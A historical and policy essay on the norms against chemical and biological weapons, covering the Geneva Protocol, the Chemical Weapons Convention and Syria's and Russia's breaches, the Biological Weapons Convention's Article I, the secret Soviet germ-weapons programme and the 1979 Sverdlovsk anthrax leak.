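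The Protocol, whose full title begins "Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War", did not forbid research, development or stockpiling. According to McCauley and Payne, states that joined also insisted on keeping a right to retaliate in kind. For the states that made these reservations, the Protocol was only a promise not to use gas first. The reservations also gave governments a respectable reason to build an arsenal, much as deterrence did for nuclear weapons. Several governments used the same justification to start germ weapons programmes.

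Some American politicians thought that even this went too far. During the Senate's hearings on the Protocol, Senator David Reed objected that it would stop the United States from gassing "the next savage race with which we find ourselves in war". He argued that American troops would have to shoot or bayonet people whom they could have blinded for an hour and then disarmed. His argument had some basis, since only about 4 per cent of gas casualties in the French, British, American, Italian and German armies had died, though the figure was over 11 per cent in the poorly protected Russian army. The United States did not join the Protocol until 1975.

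Meanwhile, the weapons became much deadlier. In the 1930s, German chemists discovered the first nerve agents, tabun and sarin, which disable an enzyme the body needs to control its muscles, so victims can no longer breathe. Germany manufactured tabun in quantity during the Second World War, which the Protocol did not forbid. The United States and the Soviet Union continued to develop and stockpile chemical weapons during the Cold War. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* reports that Russia later declared a stock of nearly 40,000 tonnes.

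### Why armies left gas unused in the Second World War

Most of the main armies had gas in the Second World War, but they largely refrained from using it on the battlefield. Some observers had expected every army to use it in the next big war after Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935–36. Historians mostly agree on why this didn't happen. Each side threatened to retaliate if the other used gas, governments and the public found it abhorrent, and the armed forces were not ready to fight with it. The Protocol reinforced the abhorrence.

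Price and Tannenwald argue that the threats and the unreadiness need explaining too. Fear of retaliation did not stop governments from firebombing cities or sinking civilian ships, although the enemy could do the same to them. Gas was also easier to defend against than most new weapons. Price and Tannenwald attribute the particular fear of gas to decades of argument that had already marked its use as a special threshold. Leaders saw gas, unlike high explosives, as a weapon they might choose not to use.

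Fear of retaliation also can't explain why the United States didn't use gas in the Pacific. Japan was in no position to threaten the United States with gas, and gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945, so at least one very senior officer did not consider gas unthinkable.

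The argument about unreadiness matters most for the difference between use norms and development norms. Before the Second World War, armies had not trained, equipped and planned for gas as they had for artillery or aircraft, so commanders who might have wanted to use it did not have a force ready to do so. Price and Tannenwald attribute much of this unreadiness to the public disgust and legal disapproval that surrounded gas after 1918 and kept it from becoming a standard weapon. If they are right, a norm that condemned only use also limited preparation, which the law still allowed.

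It is unclear how much of soldiers' neglect of gas was due to odium and how much to inconvenience, since gas depends on the wind and is a burden to transport. The essay disputes the explanation from inconvenience on the grounds that experts never settled how useful gas was, and that military establishments rated it favourably on many occasions. That seems a fair answer, but it doesn't establish how much each cause contributed.

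Revulsion at gas may have kept it out of ordinary military training, but it did not stop German chemists from inventing nerve agents or German factories from making them. One possible reason is that a laboratory can work in secret, while a general who prepares an army to fight with gas has to do it in front of thousands of soldiers. The taboo on using nuclear weapons did not have the same effect on military preparation, since the American armed forces remained fully prepared to fire them.

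### A norm for "civilised" wars

The norm protected some people better than others. Italy claimed that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of "the rank of a civilized nation". When Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that they lived "on a civilized continent" and that views differed. Price and Tannenwald suggest that the link between gas and barbarism made industrial states reluctant to use gas on each other, but weakened the norm in wars against people they did not consider civilised.

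Other governments did not always enforce the norm. The Reagan administration played down Iraq's gas attacks, according to an essay published by the American Legion (2013), which concludes that someone has to uphold a taboo when a state breaks it.

Iraq's excuses were still different from Germany's in 1915. Iraq did not admit to using gas against Iranian soldiers until the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general rule and had acted in self-defence. It never argued that gas was a humane weapon. Price and Tannenwald take this as evidence that the norm had grown stronger, since a government that broke it no longer dared to question it.

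### What the 1993 Convention added

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, forbids members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer chemical weapons, or to use them, even in retaliation for a chemical attack. Members must destroy any they hold. The convention also forbids military preparations to use chemical weapons. Revulsion at gas had slowed such preparations in the 1930s. By 1993 the great powers had less reason to refuse a ban, because nuclear weapons had made gas largely redundant for them.

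The Convention has to define chemical weapons without banning the peaceful use of chemicals such as chlorine, which choked soldiers in 1915 but also disinfects drinking water. It therefore bans chemicals by purpose and quantity instead of relying on a list, an approach known as the general purpose criterion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the Convention. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people, whether it came from a laboratory or an animal.

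The Convention also settled an old dispute about tear gas by prohibiting riot control agents as a method of warfare. During the Vietnam War, the United States dropped tear gas on Vietcong positions. Helicopters would flush people out of tunnels with the gas, and B-52 bombers would follow immediately with explosives, so the non-lethal gas helped to kill people. The United States argued that the Geneva Protocol covered only lethal chemicals, but an overwhelming number of states in the UN General Assembly disagreed.

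Inspectors can't see what a chemical is intended for, so the Convention also relies on lists, called schedules, to decide which chemicals and factories need the closest checks. Schedule 1 contains agents such as VX, ricin and saxitoxin. Members declare their relevant sites, and OPCW inspectors verify the declarations. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. Only 11 were at facilities working with Schedule 1 chemicals, while 130 were at chemical plants outside all three schedules. To check that nobody is developing a weapon, the OPCW has to visit many factories whose operators are probably doing nothing wrong. It planned 210 inspections for 2026, but its head warned in March that travel costs and security problems might prevent it from completing them.

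Declared stocks were easier to deal with. Russia had destroyed its nearly 40,000 tonnes by 2017, and the United States destroyed its last chemical weapon in 2023, which completed the verified destruction of the stocks that members had declared. The Geneva Protocol had not required states to give up any of their weapons. Some chemical weapons are still in the ground, including ones that Japanese forces abandoned in China. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items there.

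### Syria's false declaration

Syria accepted the ban on possessing chemical weapons because of an outcry over their use. In August 2013, during the country's civil war, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The American Legion essay observes that chemical weapons prompted foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. The United States threatened air strikes. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* recounts that Russia and the United States pressed Syria to avoid the strikes by joining the OPCW and handing over its stocks, and that Syria joined that September.

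Syria declared 26 sites. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared, and other countries destroyed the chemicals removed from Syria in 2014. But inspectors recorded 26 outstanding issues with the declaration from 2014 onwards and had resolved only seven of them by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

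The attacks also continued. In its latest report naming a perpetrator, published in January 2026, the OPCW's investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The attack injured 35 people and was the seventh incident the team had investigated.

The other members responded slowly. The United States launched missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, including any chlorine it did not hold for a permitted purpose. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights in the organisation. By then Syria had been in breach for more than seven years, and even after the suspension it did not make a truthful declaration.

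After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in and gave them tens of thousands of pages of documents. The OPCW now thinks more than 100 additional sites may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said this confirmed its repeated assessment since 2014 that the old government had "withheld information" (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). Syria has opened a criminal investigation, and several of the suspects are former major generals (The National, 2026).

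The OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, Eyon (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*. In August inspectors verified that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to Ibrahim (2026) in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta (2026) in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

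Even a cooperative government can lose track of weapons. In January 2026 inspectors travelled to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. They had told the Syrian authorities not to move the cylinders, but when they arrived the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that the cylinders had been moved in December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. Inspectors who visited the yard saw parts that may have come from them.

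### Novichok and a frog toxin

Russia's case is different because nobody has overthrown its government or opened its archives. In March 2018, a few months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, the nerve agent Novichok left Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England, critically ill. It also poisoned his daughter and a police officer. Four months later it killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman whose partner had found it in a perfume bottle.

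A British public inquiry into Dawn Sturgess's death reported in December 2025 that the Novichok came from Russia and was most likely from the same batch as the poison used on the Skripals, according to Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Anthony Hughes, called leaving the bottle behind "an astonishingly reckless thing to do", because even a small quantity could have killed thousands. He concluded that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia has always denied involvement and dismisses the accusations as propaganda, Gulf Daily News reported. Britain responded to the report by sanctioning the whole of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and summoning the Russian ambassador, according to Reuters.

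Under the general purpose criterion, a poison made to assassinate people is a chemical weapon whether or not it appears on a control list. The lists determine which chemicals members must declare and inspectors check. The Foreign Policy Research Institute attributes the continued production of Novichok to a loophole, because the chemicals used to make it were missing from the lists. This is only half right, since the omission made production harder to detect but did not make it legal. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, after the attack had made them widely known.

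The next case also involved a poison that was not on the lists. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020 and died in a Russian prison in 2024. Russia said he had died of natural causes. In February 2026 five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs (UK Foreign Office, *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands*, 2026). They also said they were concerned that Russia had not destroyed all of its chemical weapons. Chemists have been able to make epibatidine since the 1990s, when they hoped to turn it into a painkiller, but they gave up because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. A laboratory that makes it could therefore claim to be doing medical research.

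In response to this case, the European Union took the unusual step on 3 July 2026 of sanctioning six Russian scientists and military researchers for helping to develop chemical weapons, including epibatidine. Britain also sanctioned two Russian research staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*. Under a norm against use, governments would naturally have targeted whoever ordered the poisoning and whoever carried it out. Here they publicly punished people for laboratory work, as they ought to under a norm against development. It's unclear how much the scientists will mind, since people who work on secret military projects probably depend little on foreigners' good opinion. The sanctions also came more than two years after Navalny's death.

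### Whether the use norm or the development norm has worn better

The norm against use had a respectable record before the Convention, even without inspectors. Price and Tannenwald list wars in which one side could have used gas without fear of retaliation in kind and did not, including the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, France's war in Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. They regard Ethiopia and the Iran–Iraq war as the most significant breaches between the First World War and the mid-1990s. The victims of these two breaches numbered in the thousands.

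Since then the norm against use has looked weaker. Besides the attacks in Syria and the poisonings linked to Russia, assassins used VX to kill the half-brother of North Korea's leader at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. North Korea has never joined the Convention. In October 2025 the head of the OPCW called the growing number of allegations worldwide a "great concern" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons, and OPCW experts have confirmed tear gas in samples from the battlefield. There are also serious allegations from the civil war in Sudan. The OPCW has no authority to investigate there on its own initiative, and it needs a decision by its members to set up a team to identify perpetrators anywhere other than Syria.

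Even so, hardly anyone defends poison gas. Governments accused of using it deny the charge, so in Adler-Nissen's terms they reject the stigma but not the norm. Some critics wonder why gas should be a red line when ordinary bombs kill far more people. Richard Price, who wrote a book on the chemical taboo, conceded on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013) that dying from gas is not necessarily worse than dying from other weapons. He also accepted that condemning gas helps make conventional weapons look normal, but still thought the taboo worth upholding.

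The development norm helped eliminate the world's two largest chemical arsenals, which the use norm never attempted to do. The end of the Cold War also contributed, because it left the owners with little use for the weapons. The development norm works best on governments that are willing to comply. Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration for over a decade but could not expose what it had left out, and the clearest evidence of an undeclared Russian programme came from its victims. A hidden stock is harder to detect than a gas attack, which produces casualties and samples, because the stock may leave no evidence until someone uses it.

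The comparison is also imperfect because the 1993 Convention bans use as well, and the two norms now support each other. The outcry over the Ghouta attack led Syria to join the Convention, which forbade it to possess chemical weapons. The ban on possession in turn limits the scale on which a government can use them. A government that has to hide its programme can still poison a dissident or gas a village, but it would struggle to build up stockpiles and train an army for chemical warfare on the scale of the First World War without anyone noticing.

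## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban on development and possession

Governments banned the development of biological weapons two decades before they banned the development of poison gas. Before that, the 1925 Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of these weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological weapons but does not expressly forbid using them.

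### Germ weapons under a ban on use

Japan signed the Geneva Protocol, but by 1932 it had set up Unit 731 in Manchuria. There it turned the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague into weapons under the guise of public health research, as Suresh recounts in *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*. During the Second World War, Canada, France, Germany, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States also ran biological warfare programmes, according to Rissanen's *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Some of these were only defensive. Canada, France and Britain closed theirs in the 1950s.

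The American offensive programme ran from 1943 to 1969. Its scientists developed agents to destroy crops and worked out how to spread anthrax from the air. The norm against use held fairly well for more than forty years, even as several governments developed biological weapons. Apart from Japan's attacks during the Second World War, states hardly ever used them.

### Britain separates germs from gas

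Diplomats had long wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. They debated this through the 1950s and 1960s, usually as part of proposals for general disarmament, but reached no agreement. In 1968 Britain circulated a working paper proposing a separate treaty on biological warfare (The Trench, *Meaning of Emergency Assistance*, 2018). According to Goldblat's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997), it had become clear by the end of the 1960s that states would not agree to ban both at once, and Britain and a few other Western countries wanted to start with biological weapons.

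Britain presented a full draft to the disarmament committee in Geneva on 10 July 1969. The minister responsible, Fred Mulley, told Parliament that day that the draft would ban "not only the use, but also the production and possession" of biological agents for warfare (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*).

Most delegations were unenthusiastic about the idea. The Soviet Union objected that the Geneva Protocol and UN resolutions had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. It also warned that a treaty on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. By late November only Canada had declared support for the British draft.

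### Nixon gives up the American programme

Earlier that year, Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, had asked for an immediate review of American chemical and biological weapons. He told his staff that the usual abbreviation, CBW, lumped together two separate programmes, according to the document summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the UN, warned Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that the American delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government did not settle its position.

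On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. He said germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations. He also promised to support the principles of the British draft (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*).

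The secret order that carried out the decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), abolishes the term CBW, as Laird had wanted, and replaces it with "The Chemical Warfare Program" and "The Biological Research Program". The chemical programme was to deter other countries from using gas and to allow retaliation if they did, but the order gives germ weapons no such role. Nixon's advisers had apparently concluded that the United States could deter a germ attack without germs of its own. Suresh attributes the decision partly to the success of nuclear deterrence and partly to how impractical biological weapons were for strategic purposes.

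Nixon's decision left it unclear whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. Toxins are poisonous chemicals that living things produce, and the press reported that American officials disagreed about how to classify them. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxin weapons too. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over about three years without waiting for a treaty.

Other governments took the British proposal more seriously after the American announcement. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union suddenly changed its position and introduced its own draft, which covered only biological weapons and toxins. In August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint text. The Convention took effect in March 1975 and now has 189 member states, according to UNODA.

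Rissanen points out that all members of the Biological Weapons Convention have the same rights and obligations, unlike members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government accused of making biological weapons can't respond that the treaty lets its accusers keep theirs, as Iran could about nuclear weapons. The United States could support a rule that applied equally to all members in 1971 because it had already decided to give up biological weapons.

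### Article I, clause by clause

The core of the Convention is a single sentence in Article I, in which members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop or possess biological weapons. An earlier draft, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, contained only a promise "not to" do so. The added words matter because many states had joined the Geneva Protocol on condition that they could retaliate in kind. Under Article I, a member may not start making germ weapons even after an enemy attacks it with them.

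The convention forbids its members to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. Each of these acts is a breach by itself, so a state breaks its promise if it designs a germ weapon and then abandons the project, or if it inherits an old stock and fails to get rid of it. "Otherwise acquire" covers buying a weapon or accepting one as a gift. Article II gave members with existing stocks nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy them or convert them to peaceful purposes.

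The ban on possession covers "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", without listing diseases. In 1970 the World Health Organization described biological agents as ones that depend on multiplying inside the target organism, and Goldblat treats this as the authoritative definition. Toxins don't multiply, so the drafters named them separately. The wording includes toxins made by a chemist without using any organism.

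The ban applies only to agents whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Without this limit, hospitals could not keep samples of dangerous bacteria and vaccine makers would have to close.

A second paragraph of the article forbids weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to spread these agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which items this covered. The United States objected, saying the paragraph covered items whose design showed that they could have no other use or that their makers intended them for the forbidden use. Goldblat thinks few items would meet that standard. A crop sprayer, for example, could spread anthrax, but its design does not show that anyone intended it to.

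### The missing word

The British draft had expressly banned use. In November 1971 Joseph Godber, another British minister, told Parliament that the final text came directly from the Soviet draft of that March, and that the loss of the ban on use was one of the main differences from the British draft (Hansard 1971).

Diplomats still disagreed 25 years later, at the treaty's fourth review conference, about why the Convention did not explicitly ban use. Some said it had no need to repeat the Geneva Protocol's ban. One delegation suspected a connection with the states that had reserved a right to retaliate, according to the BWC Review Conference's *Chairman's Summary*. Those states might not have wanted to give up that right. If so, the omission raised doubts about whether the Convention banned use at all.

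The lack of an explicit ban on use left a gap, because some members of the Convention had never joined the Geneva Protocol and others had joined it with reservations. The Convention says that it does not limit the obligations states took on under the Protocol, which suggests that the reservations survived. A state with such a reservation could therefore claim a right to retaliate with biological weapons, even though it had promised never to possess them. When China joined in 1984, it called the omission a defect that members should correct "at an appropriate time".

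In 1996, Iran proposed adding the word "use" to the treaty's title and to Article I. Other members condemned the use of germ weapons just as firmly, but many opposed the amendment. They feared that changing one article would encourage states to reopen others. An amendment would also bind only the states that accepted it, so any that did not would appear to condone germ warfare.

The conference took note of Iran's proposal and settled the question by interpreting the convention. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) states that any use of biological agents that is not consistent with peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I". The ICRC's *1972 Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological Weapons and their Destruction* explains that "use presupposes possession". Article I forbids members to possess biological weapons in any circumstances, so a member that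 attacks with them violates it.

Once a government decides to spray germs on a city, it is no longer keeping them for a peaceful purpose. Keeping them then also becomes a breach, even if they came from a lawful laboratory stock.

A ban on possessing a weapon implies a ban on using it, but the reverse is not true, since states kept arsenals of poison gas in the twentieth century while its use in war was banned. Members of the Convention declared at earlier review conferences that it rules out use, and a paper for the seventh BWC Review Conference, in 2011, repeats the wording of the 1996 declaration.

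### The same bacterium in two buildings

The limit in Article I is called the general purpose criterion, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also uses. The bacterium that causes anthrax shows how the criterion works.

A vaccine laboratory keeps several strains of a bacterium. Its staff grow a small amount, vaccinate some animals, expose them to the disease and see which survive. This is lawful because the negotiators understood "prophylactic" to cover diagnosis, treatment and immunisation. A weapons plant that grows one of the same strains in the same kind of tank to fill bombs breaches the Convention as soon as the work begins, even if its staff have not yet filled any bombs. The bombs are a separate breach under the second paragraph of Article I.

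The bacterium is the same in both buildings. If the director of the vaccine laboratory decided to supply the army with a weapon, the laboratory's stock would become illegal even though the bacteria had not changed.

The words "types" and "quantities" indicate what an outsider should look at. Several tonnes of anthrax would be very hard to explain in a country that vaccinates a few thousand soldiers and farm workers. But Goldblat notes that members have never agreed how much of an agent each peaceful purpose requires, and they need not declare what they hold. The criterion is therefore much more useful when the purpose is known.

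"Protective" has a narrow meaning. During the negotiations, delegates explained that it covered things such as masks, air filters, detectors and decontamination equipment. It does not permit a state to keep germs for defence, retaliation or deterrence. A government that stored a little anthrax only to deter an attacker would be in breach, even if it sincerely considered this protection. States with nuclear and chemical weapons had justified possessing them as a deterrent, but under this definition states cannot justify possessing germ weapons in the same way.

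Defining weapons by purpose has also kept the treaty up to date. A list drawn up in 1972 would have left out agents that genetic engineering later made possible. The 1996 conference could declare that Article I covered genetic engineering and the results of genome studies without amending it. The conference also confirmed that the ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals, which would include the American anti-crop work.

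### Why the treaty does not name research

The convention does not list research among the acts it forbids. Goldblat suggests that the drafters may have left it out because civilian research is hard to tell apart from military research, whether defensive or offensive. For example, measurements of how long anthrax survives in the air would help both an engineer designing an alarm and someone planning an attack.

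Research is also hard to separate from development in biology, and most of the work may be finished before it has clearly become development. A nuclear weapon eventually requires plutonium or enriched uranium and a large industrial plant to make it, but a biologist can develop a warfare agent in an ordinary research laboratory, and others can then quickly produce it in significant quantities.

American officials saw the difficulty before Nixon made his decision. At a meeting in October 1969, they asked for a paper that would "clarify the distinction between offensive and defensive R&D", according to minutes held by the Nixon Library (2019). Nixon then said publicly that biological programmes would be confined to defence, but the secret order did not "preclude research into those offensive aspects" of biological agents that the government needed to understand to plan its defences.

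There is a good argument for the exception, since nobody can test a mask or a vaccine against a threat they do not understand. But defensive research can itself create more dangerous germs, as when a scientist makes one to see whether existing vaccines would stop it. This work is lawful if the scientist really is trying to improve the vaccine and holds no more of the germ than that requires, but the same experiments would be weapons development if the aim were to get around an enemy's vaccine. Suresh adds that the United States resisted limits in the treaty that might have restricted its defensive work.

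Members put some limits on experiments in the 1996 declaration, which states that releasing dangerous germs or toxins in the open air without a peaceful justification is inconsistent with Article I. They also appealed to scientists to refrain from work that breaches the Convention, and recommended teaching its prohibitions in medical, scientific and military courses. Because the norm applies before any weapon exists, laboratory researchers need to know about it and judge their own purposes as well as their methods.

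"Hostile intentions, like any other intentions, cannot be verified," Goldblat writes, and the Convention does not provide for routine inspections. He also points out that honest states can suffer, because secret defensive work can look just like offensive work at certain stages. A government that is only making vaccines may be accused of making weapons. Stigma works best when people can see who has broken the ban, but a guilty government can give the same explanation as an innocent one, and outsiders often have no good way to tell which is lying.

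### Revulsion or indifference

Scholars have explained the treaty's origin in two ways. One explanation, which Bentley (2023) defends in *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, is that the treaty wrote into law a revulsion people already felt. A germ weapon is invisible and works inside the victim's body, and the victim may pass the disease on to others. Bentley thinks disgust at this has always been a major reason armies do not plan to fight with disease.

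There is good evidence for her view. People have regarded the use of poison and disease in war as treacherous since ancient times. The Convention's preamble describes the use of germ weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, said that the agreement would get the taboo "on the books". Leonard had some reason to present his treaty favorably, but his remark fits the earlier history.

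On the other account, the great powers gave up little by accepting the treaty, because they thought they had little use for the weapons. Germ weapons are hard to make and control, and a contagious disease may spread back to the army that released it. A country with nuclear weapons already had a more reliable way to threaten its enemies. It would also have had a selfish reason to support a ban, since germ weapons might have given poorer states a cheap way to threaten it. Nixon's public reasons fit this account at least as well as the first, since an "unpredictable" and "uncontrollable" weapon is a poor weapon as well as a cruel one.

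Governments' treatment of gas supports the second account. In the speech that renounced germ weapons, Nixon said the use of chemical weapons had been "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", a phrase the preamble later applied to germ weapons. Yet he kept the chemical arsenal for retaliation. Both kinds of weapon disgusted people, but the United States gave up only the one for which it saw no military need.

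*Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says the American programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" just when Nixon ended it. This counts against the idea that the weapons did not work, though a country can do without a working weapon if it has others. A lack of military need also does not explain why governments wanted a permanent treaty, since they could have let the programmes lapse. Revulsion probably helps to explain why they wanted one, and it meant few governments would have wanted to argue in public for keeping germ weapons.

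The two accounts are therefore compatible for the United States, which found the weapons repugnant and could easily do without them. They fit the Soviet Union less well, because it signed the same treaty and secretly kept its programme going. Its leaders must have thought germ weapons were worth having, and any revulsion they felt did not stop them.

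## The Soviet programme and other breaches of the biological ban

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), written testimony to the US Congress, reports that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their germ weapons programme a few months earlier. The programme became illegal when the Convention took effect in March 1975, but continued until at least 1992. The treaty did not provide for inspections that might have exposed it. Leitenberg says that the British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but that the Americans and the Soviets left both out of the text they agreed.

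### Weapons work behind a civilian front

Soviet scientists had worked on germ weapons since the late 1920s. At first they used natural microbes and tried to breed deadlier or hardier strains from them. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that from about 1972 they also used genetic engineering, which was then new. They wanted bacteria that antibiotics could not kill, and microbes with altered surfaces that would get past vaccines and detection systems.

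Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran many of them, and others belonged to Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science, estimated that about 70,000 people worked on germ weapons, some 40,000 of them at Biopreparat. This is one man's estimate. Only about 9,000 of the Biopreparat staff were scientists or engineers. By comparison, the American programme employed roughly 3,000 people in all at its height, according to McCauley and Payne.

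Whether the Convention bans a germ depends on its purpose, so a civilian front was a good disguise. At least seven or eight Soviet plants were meant to be ready for a major war with the United States. Together they could have started producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. A government with such plants does not need a large stockpile in peacetime, so an inspector who looked only for finished weapons would have missed much of the danger.

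By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems, but its stocks still consisted of genetically unmodified strains. The weapons were sprays and small bombs for aircraft that could reach Alaska but not the rest of the United States. Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

### What Soviet leaders believed about the Americans

The United States may have encouraged the Soviet programme by accident. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. Even after Nixon gave up germ weapons in November 1969, a double agent told the Soviets that the American programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the false messages stopped by the middle of that year.

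Leitenberg and Zilinskas's long history of the Soviet programme, published in 2012, calls the deception "a horrendous mistake". The deception may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme, according to a summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also suggest that Soviet officials made more anthrax because they thought the United States was doing so, as Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports.

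Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, and had found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee documents he had seen. Soviet intelligence had also failed to find any site of the supposed American work. But the documents date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what leaders thought in 1971. The leaders may also have had other reasons for breaking the treaty but made more anthrax because of the false messages.

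Zilinskas describes another motive, which came from the scientists. Soviet biology was well behind Western biology, and some researchers who wanted the state to pay for genetic engineering decided to "play the military card". A norm against developing a weapon depends heavily on researchers being willing to refuse the work, but here influential researchers were asking for it. The documents that would show which motive mattered most are still secret.

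Inspections might have helped compliant governments as well as exposing violators. The United States had closed its offensive programme, but the treaty gave it no way to prove this to anyone who believed the double agent.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to fall ill with fever, coughs and shortness of breath. Those who died did so, on average, about three days later. They had caught anthrax from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran without it for several hours, and spores blew out over the neighbourhood.

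The newspaper Dawn reported that the military did not tell the civilian authorities what had happened, so local health officials had to decide for themselves how to respond. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Medical teams disinfected homes, fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and police shot stray dogs. Clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 people, and about four-fifths of them took it. Officials also put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and burned meat found in vehicles entering the city from the south.

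When Western newspapers reported the anthrax epidemic in 1980, Soviet journals gave the official explanation that people had eaten meat from infected animals or touched the animals. This was reasonable, since anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution. In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the same explanation at meetings in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 in the gut and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several of his later co-authors attended and came away thinking that the explanation was plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

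Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, who published *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, on visits in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so they had to reconstruct the list of victims. They started with the names of 68 people whose families the Russian government had compensated. They checked these against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes, and interviewed relatives and survivors. They dropped three names because preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. Their final table lists 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

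The team then had to work out where people had been during the day in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors. They mapped most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners and people on holiday at their homes. This put 57 patients in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, which ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it, bringing the total to 60.

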